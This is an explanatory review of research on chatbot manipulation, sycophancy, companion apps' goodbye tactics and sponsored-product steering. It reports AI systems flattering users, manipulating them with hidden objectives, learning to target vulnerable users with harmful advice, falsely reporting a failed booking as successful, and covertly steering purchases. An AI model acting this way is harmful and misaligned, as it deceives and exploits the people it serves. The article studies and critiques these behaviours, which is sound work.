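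The researchers gave each condition a vulnerability score between 0 and 1. Authority scored highest at 0.58, followed by urgency (0.53), majority opinion (0.49) and the common good (0.46). Neutral replies scored 0.22. Scores rose with the intensity of the pressure, and after a week authority still had the largest effect by the researchers' measure.

These numbers are hard to interpret, because the score combines three things:

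score = a · C + b · (1 − T) + c · E

C is how often people complied, T is a measure of trust and E is emotional reaction. Asif and colleagues recorded whether people complied with each suggestion, but they report neither those rates nor the weights a, b and c. An alarming message could therefore raise the score by upsetting people who then refused to follow it. Asif and colleagues also describe T as the change in trust in AI, so as the formula stands, someone who becomes more suspicious of the chatbot would count as more vulnerable.

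The paper also gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for the same link between pressure intensity and the vulnerability score. The main effect size, 0.41, is about twice what its test statistic implies. The study is some evidence that people react differently to pressured and neutral wording, but it can't show how many more of them would take a chatbot's bad advice.

### Simulated users

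Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and ethics boards limit what a chatbot may say to them. Many benchmarks (standard tests run on different models) therefore use a language model to play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way in 1,000 scenarios covering emotional support, consumer advice, life planning, civic issues and decisions where the rules are unclear.

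In each scenario, the tested model received a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses. It wrote a private plan before each of its four replies. GPT-4o played the user, who could see the replies but not the plans. Another copy of GPT-4o then read everything and scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum of 150.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly higher than the other nine models. The most common strategies were excessive flattery and empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and appearing neutral while trying to steer the user. No model flatly denied facts the user had described. Four of the five models ranked highest for general ability were also the four most manipulative, so Yue and colleagues suggested that ability may increase the risk. The exception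 was GPT-5.4, which ranked second in ability but scored much lower for manipulation. The pattern might also arise because more capable models are better at pursuing whatever objective they are given.

The benchmark's scores for the effect on users need much more caution. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and the user's resistance to it, which would be very strong in a study of people. But the instructions for the simulated user gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the model targeted its weaknesses, so a link between manipulation and yielding was built in. The same judge also scored both manipulation and resistance from the same transcript. The correlation uses averages for each model and type of scenario, which hide the variation between individual conversations.

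The manipulation scores also depend on the judge. The software judge was instructed to look for as many strategies as possible and not to give zeros lightly, which probably raised the totals. As a check, 14 trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations. After adjusting for each annotator's scoring habits, the correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.459, so the two sets shared only about a fifth of their variation. They tended to rise and fall together but often differed on individual conversations.

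Simulated users are more useful for comparing models and instructions under the same conditions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its average scores fell by 1.41 points for encouraging dependence and 1.03 points for emotional blackmail. Instructions to push for a particular outcome raised both scores. With GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction changed the simulated user's resistance much. Before deploying a new system prompt, a company could run thousands of such conversations to check whether it makes the chatbot more manipulative.

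The rates of manipulation in these simulations may not match those with real users. DeepMind's researchers ran their policy test with both simulated users and real people. They found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of the tactics chatbot's replies to simulated users, against 30.3% of its replies to real people. For the goal-only chatbot, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. The tactics chatbot had the higher rate in both settings, but each chatbot's rate was more than twice as high with simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated users behave differently in conversation.

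## Why would a model flatter or mislead its user when nobody asked it to?

In the manipulation experiments, someone had given the chatbot a hidden goal. A chatbot without one can still tell the retired woman that a bad plan for her savings is good. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of its user more than the facts support. The training on human approval described earlier can produce this tendency.

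### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose the woman says she wants to put all her savings into shares in her former employer. One reply praises her knowledge of the company. Another warns that she could lose everything if the company fails. The developer shows both replies to 100 raters. Twenty know enough about investing to see the danger, and they choose the warning. Of the other 80, 60 choose the praise and 20 the warning. The praise gets 60 votes and the warning 40, although none of the raters wanted her to lose money.

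The developer then fits a scoring rule to votes like these. In one standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. The odds here are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the praise scores about 0.41 higher than the warning.

Finally, the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. If these were the only two replies, the ideal result would be

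new odds of praise = old odds × e^(0.41/β)

where β sets how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Say the model originally praised the plan 30% of the time. With β at 0.2, it ends up praising the plan about three-quarters of the time, and with β at 0.1, 96% of the time. A modest majority among the raters has become something the model does almost every time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general version of this argument (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). To a first approximation, training increases agreement whenever replies that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than replies that don't. The paper reports that such gaps were common in its computational experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. It proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies. In the savings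 example, a penalty of 0.41 would leave the model praising the plan 30% of the time, as before. But applying the penalty everywhere would also discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right.

### Do raters really prefer agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta checked how often people's votes favour the more agreeable reply. They used a language model to grade how far each reply validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The model's grades matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

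In Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, paid workers choosing the more helpful of two replies picked the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The rest were ties. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in both collections, close to the 60% in the savings example. People in Community Alignment, a collection that sampled five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no preference for agreement (15.8% against 14.3%).

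Many of these votes were reasonable, because the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. Where the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the result depended on who was voting. More agreeable replies led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally like flattery. A model trained on votes that rewarded agreement for good reasons might still learn to agree when it shouldn't.

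Flattery may come from language models used as judges, as well as from raters. Developers give these judges written instructions about what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to emphasise values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

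*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested warmth more directly. The researchers asked models the same questions with and without a user's mistaken belief attached, to separate errors caused by deference from those caused by ignorance. They found that training for warmth can increase the errors caused by deference.

Information about the user can make a trained model more sycophantic. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Long but impersonal text lowered it slightly. A chatbot that remembers the retired woman's opinions may therefore be more likely to repeat them to her.

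### Learning whom to mislead

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks cost developers nothing, unlike ratings from paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen if developers trained on those clicks. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The same model simulated the users and their ratings, except in one kind of conversation, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

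They tried four kinds of conversation, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- Some users wanted support for a harmful urge, such as stealing or taking drugs, and rewarded replies that gave it. The model learned to encourage them.
- Others asked for help booking a trip, but the booking software returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling.
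- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, got advice that left out the risks.
- On political questions, the model came to agree strongly with even extreme views.

Most people with a harmful urge probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues also varied how many users in the first group did. Even when only 2% rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their background. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

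A developer could easily miss this because, with 2% of users open to such influence, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When Williams and colleagues had a similar model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

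The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the conversations about harmful urges and politics, the filter removed much of the worst material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

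The experiment shows that a training method can find a small group of people who reward harmful advice, even if nobody intends it to. It can't show how many real people would do so, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. They concede that the set-up for undecided users was unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

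Filtering has remained unreliable since then. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, cite two 2026 studies in which carefully filtered training data still produced sycophancy, and say that no training-stage fix is yet established. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of raters matters as much as the use of ratings. The clearest evidence about users' clicks comes from a product that hundreds of millions of people were using.

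### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

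OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks.

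OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, which it later called "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

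OpenAI could not have detected this problem from users' approval, because the extra flattery was part of what they approved of. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A person who is encouraged to quit a job may click thumbs-up that evening and, a month later, regret having quit.

Flattery can also be deliberate. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* cites former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin's account that developers trained a model to flatter after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities.

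### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, approved of what users had done or planned to do. They tested the models between March and August 2025.

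Their headline finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but that wording probably understates the difference. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, human advisers affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was "48% higher". The Decoder reports gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points for individual models, so the 48 must be percentage points too. The models therefore affirmed the action about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate.

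But these rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, about 885 of the 3,027 for the typical model. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies and those that simply answered the question. They report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. A model that answered at random would have sided with the writer half the time, so the average is weaker evidence of bias than it may appear. The last test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved of 47% on average, again counting only clear answers.

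### What approval did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

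In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat their behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. The table shows the estimated effect of the approving replies compared with the disapproving ones, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

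| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
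| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, participants' conviction that they were in the right rose by between 25% and 62%, and their willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, fell by between 10% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

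Neither a friendly tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI made a detectable difference to these judgements. People trusted advice less when they thought a machine had written it, but the advice influenced them just as much. The effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. In the real conversations, participants mentioned objectivity about as often when the model had approved of them as when it had disapproved.

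The approving model may have had its effect partly by leaving out the other person's point of view. In the real conversations, fewer than one in ten of its replies encouraged the participant to consider it.

These experiments compared a model that took the participant's side with one that took the other side. They had no group that received balanced advice or no advice, so they can't show whether approval made people more stubborn, or disapproval made them more contrite, than they would have been otherwise. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured intentions just after a single exchange, not whether anyone later made peace.

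### The letter and the reply

In July 2026, *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect, and called sycophancy a predictable result of training on users' preferences. His main criticism was that the human comparison relied on highly rated online comments and expert answers, which may not represent how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. He added that reducing sycophancy could make models seem less empathetic and less useful (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

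In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on what people expect from a chatbot, such as advice, editing or an outside opinion. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users see chatbots as neutral. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They conceded that friends and relatives might answer differently, and that nobody yet knows in which direction.

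The reply is convincing to someone who wants an impartial opinion. The retired woman's sister might also praise her plan, but the woman would know her sister was fond of her and could discount the praise.

### Does ordinary advice make people more extreme?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another player. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chatbot.

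The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. It also improved accuracy on questions with correct answers. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

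The extra sycophancy weakened this effect, but people still did not end up detectably further apart than those without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the arguments and partly discount the flattery. Participants who used AI less than once a week moved less towards the other side, which may mean they discounted the flattery less.

These findings and those of Cheng and colleagues can both be true. Biased advice that still includes some opposing arguments may help people choose an investment, while advice that hardly mentions the other person's view could make a quarrel worse. A decision in an experiment is also less personal than a fight with a relative, and it is weak evidence of what happens when a chatbot agrees for weeks with someone who is losing touch with reality.

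The two studies also seem to conflict on what users want. Cheng's participants preferred approval to disapproval, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like agreement only up to a point. If so, a company that wants customers to return has a reason to keep some flattery, but not to increase it without limit.

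### When agreement is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a model's agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification, because a test that counted every agreement as a fault would reward a model for being contrary. A model should agree with someone who is right, and it has no reason to dispute a personal preference or a religious belief as if it were a factual mistake.

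Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish being kind to users from giving in to them. In one of their examples, a user insists that the earth is flat and says that friends have just humiliated them for believing it. The model should say that the earth is round and acknowledge that the humiliation hurt. A model can also be right to change its position. If a manager suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, the model should accept this if the manager produces a message in which the colleague admits it, but not merely because the manager repeats the claim.

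The retired woman may be attached to her old employer and frightened of choosing badly. A chatbot can acknowledge both feelings and still tell her that putting all her savings into one company is dangerous. If she then explains that she also has a generous pension and can afford the loss, the chatbot would be right to soften its verdict in response to this new information.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

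Developers have tried to reduce sycophancy since 2025. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the technical document for GPT-5 describes a training reward meant to reduce it. Measurements so far don't show steady improvement across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0.

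Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models that were current in September 2026. A simulated user sent each model five messages, pushing for a particular answer and adapting to the replies. Another language model judged whether the tested model had yielded without good reason or flattered the user, and separately whether it had ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings.

With an ordinary system prompt, the rate of sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% of conversations for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all of them (94%) came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those in which one of the models had already failed, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

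An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failures sharply, to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra, but it also made the models colder, as Meng had warned in the letter. In a separate set of conversations designed to test emotional support, Gemini mishandled the user's feelings in 41.8% of conversations, up from 5.5%, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 15.5%, up from 0.9%.

Most of this sycophancy seems avoidable. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9% and GPT-6 Astra's was 8.2%. All four models tested with the prompt handled feelings at least as well as before. They tuned the prompt to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

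Models also tend to defer to apparent experts in professional settings. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five chatbots on diagnostic questions with misleading hints. Sycophancy rates ranged from 12.5% for Grok with an ordinary hint to 54.0% for Gemini with one that appeared to come from an authority. Across the models, an authoritative hint nearly tripled the odds of a sycophantic answer.

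## Do companies design chatbots to keep or sell to their users?

Some companion apps often pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, and a chatbot instructed to promote certain products can more than double the share of people who choose them. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company asked for such behaviour or left it in place, because they can't see the company's system prompts or what it rewards in training.

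### How a company's interest enters a conversation

Suppose the retired woman subscribes to a companion chatbot, marketed as a friend or confidant, and talks to it in the evenings. The company wants her to keep paying. If the app carries advertisements, each extra message also lets the company show her another one, and what she says about her life helps it choose which. Most of the time the company's interests match hers, since she would cancel an app that bored her. They conflict when she wants to go to bed, when she would be better off ringing her sister, or when she asks which of two products to buy and the company earns a commission on the worse one.

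A company can write its interests into the system prompt, for example by telling the chatbot to mention a sponsor first. The chatbot's persona, the character it plays, can serve those interests less visibly. A character described as lonely and devoted will probably protest when the user says goodnight, even if no instruction mentions goodbyes. The company can also train the model to produce longer conversations or more return visits. Training would then favour whatever phrases keep people talking, much as training on users' approval favours flattery.

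### Goodbyes on companion apps

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user leaves. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Each app gave 200 responses, and two of the researchers judged which were manipulative.

The rate of manipulative responses was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

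Of the manipulative responses, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that the chatbot would suffer, 20% pressed for an answer and 16% hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the character tried to restrain the user, for example by grabbing an arm in a written stage direction, and 3% carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. These shares add up to 107%, presumably because some responses used more than one tactic.

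De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit users' goodbyes. Their test shows that the platforms allow this behaviour, but can't establish whether anyone designed it. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters. A clingy reply could come from a user's description of a jealous boyfriend, or from romantic fiction in the training data. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

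### Did people stay?

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to stop using such an app.

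| Response to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

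All five manipulative messages kept people in the conversation longer than the polite farewell did. The paper's claim that engagement rose up to 14-fold fits only the number of messages, for which the averages give a ratio of about 16. Time spent rose sixfold at most. An extra 82 seconds is a small loss, but repeated every night it would add up to about eight hours a year. Nobody has tested whether the effect lasts through that much repetition. It doesn't seem to depend on knowing the chatbot for long, because in a third experiment the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

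The "one more thing" message made people more curious, but it didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more, and enjoyment was not why people stayed. Anger helped explain the extra messages for all five tactics, but not the extra time, probably because angry people typed a short retort and left. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which the participant replied. In 75% the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. When Jessie grabbed the user's arm, about a third of the people who replied reacted with discomfort or hostility.

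The experiment probably overstates how much of the effect comes from manipulation. The polite farewell closed the conversation, whereas most of the other messages invited a reply. No group received a friendly question, such as one about their plans for the evening, which might also have kept people for a minute. Participants also said goodbye when the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who wanted to leave.

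The teasing message, which worked best, did not detectably increase people's intention to stop using the app. A company that tracked only cancellations and complaints would therefore have reason to keep it and remove the needy and aggressive messages.

### Testing models for dark patterns

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that leads people to act against their own intentions, such as a website that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, applied the idea to language models, using prompts that try to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

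- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or encouraging attachment, for example by posing as a friend
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphisation, or claiming human traits
- harmful generation
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while rewriting or summarising it

Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *DarkBench+* that 14 models showed the behaviour in response to an average of 48% of these prompts. Their own benchmark has 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and adds four categories. One covers exploiting what the user doesn't know, and another covers evading difficult questions. The other two cover misleading uses of displayed reasoning and apply only to models that display it.

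Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models from 2025 and earlier. In English, the rate averaged 28.9% across categories, but was 75.2% for user retention and 2.1% for anthropomorphisation. The table gives the English results for some of the models.

| Model | User retention | Brand bias | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 41% | 1% | 38% |
| o3 | 59% | 14% | 36% |
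| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 19% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 19% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 43% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 96% | 32% | 37% |

A high score doesn't show that a company wanted the behaviour. Gemma scored higher for user retention than Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though anyone can download Gemma and run it on their own computer, where Google earns nothing from a longer conversation. Training on human writing and human approval may be enough to make a model act like a friend when a lonely person asks it to.

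Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-Flash) judged the replies by majority vote, and two of them were also among the models tested. GPT-4o had one of the lowest user retention rates, which might reflect leniency towards its own style, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 91%. Liu and colleagues had three experts check a sample of the verdicts, but the main text of their paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with the judges. At least one of the paper's averages also looks wrong. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning is listed with an English average of 11.7%, but the eight category rates behind that figure average almost 17%.

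MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that its model judge matched the majority of an outside expert panel in 83.3% of cases. The experts agreed with each other only weakly to moderately, depending on the behaviour (0.12 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so part of the difficulty in judging these behaviours is deciding what should count.

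In ImpactBench, ten recent models avoided soliciting continued engagement in only 1.7% of emotionally oriented conversations. That is one conversation out of 60, because each model gets six scenarios per behaviour. A failure rate that high suggests the test may count ordinary follow-up questions, which a good listener also asks, as soliciting engagement. MIT Media Lab describes its results as stress tests, not estimates of how often models do this in everyday use.

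### Selling through conversation

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

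The detection score in the table is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were in fact sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
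| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Telling the chatbot to persuade people made a large difference to how often they chose sponsored books, but listing those books first made little difference, even in a chat. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, so a customer who checked every sentence might find nothing untrue. They praised the sponsored books and either attached warnings to the others or described them in a few flat words. Playing down the alternatives was the tactic most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary it at random.

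The labels and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests the true effect could range from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Labels may help a little, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

The participants lost very little. In the chatbot groups, each sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to the chatbot's search, so it probably suited the reader about as well as the others. The book was also free, and when the researchers offered a $1 bonus instead, roughly two-thirds of participants took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. People may resist more when they are spending their own money. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage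 points in the persuasion groups and about one point in the search group.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier research in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the deployer's instructions gently favoured it. The paper repeated the test on 12 models and looked for ways users could avoid the sponsored recommendation. The most effective short request from the user cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Such a request takes little effort, but it only helps users who suspect they need it.

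### What the companies say about advertising

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear below the replies, and subscribers to the more expensive plans don't see them. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers bid in an auction and the system matches ads to the current conversation. If users allow personalisation, the system also draws on their wider use of ChatGPT.

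OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers will not see conversations, and that the company does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, rules out ads in conversations that reveal loneliness, grief, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Approved investment firms may advertise in the United States, so an American in the retired woman's position might see a broker's ad below a sensible reply about her savings.

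If the replies really are independent, this arrangement is more like placing sponsored books first than telling the chatbot to sell them, so the e-book experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect. But OpenAI has described a future format in which users could ask questions directly through an ad before buying. If a model answered them on the advertiser's behalf, it would be much closer to the chatbot told to sell books.

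Outsiders can't easily check the promise of independence. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust replies from a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reports that early tests had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that the ads didn't annoy users, but it is little evidence that users weren't steered, because most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice being steered.

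Anthropic, by contrast, says in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will remain free of ads. It argues that even clearly separate ads would give the company a reason to prolong conversations when the most useful one might be short. This policy also suits Anthropic commercially, because it earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, but selling subscriptions also gives a company reasons to want people to return. Google appears to be moving towards ads. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that Google DeepMind is hiring an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app that use clues from several messages.

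### Are companions good for the people who use them?

Cafés, novelists and football clubs want people to come back, and this isn't generally considered wrong in itself. Many users say they value their companion chatbots, and De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research showing that such conversations can relieve loneliness. This is a good defence of offering a companion, but a weaker one of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, since the people who stayed longer weren't expecting to enjoy the conversation more.

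Randomised trials have not found that ordinary use does much harm over a few weeks. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend three weeks either chatting daily with Replika or playing word games. They detected no overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, people assigned to use a companion may be less likely to become attached than people who go looking for one.

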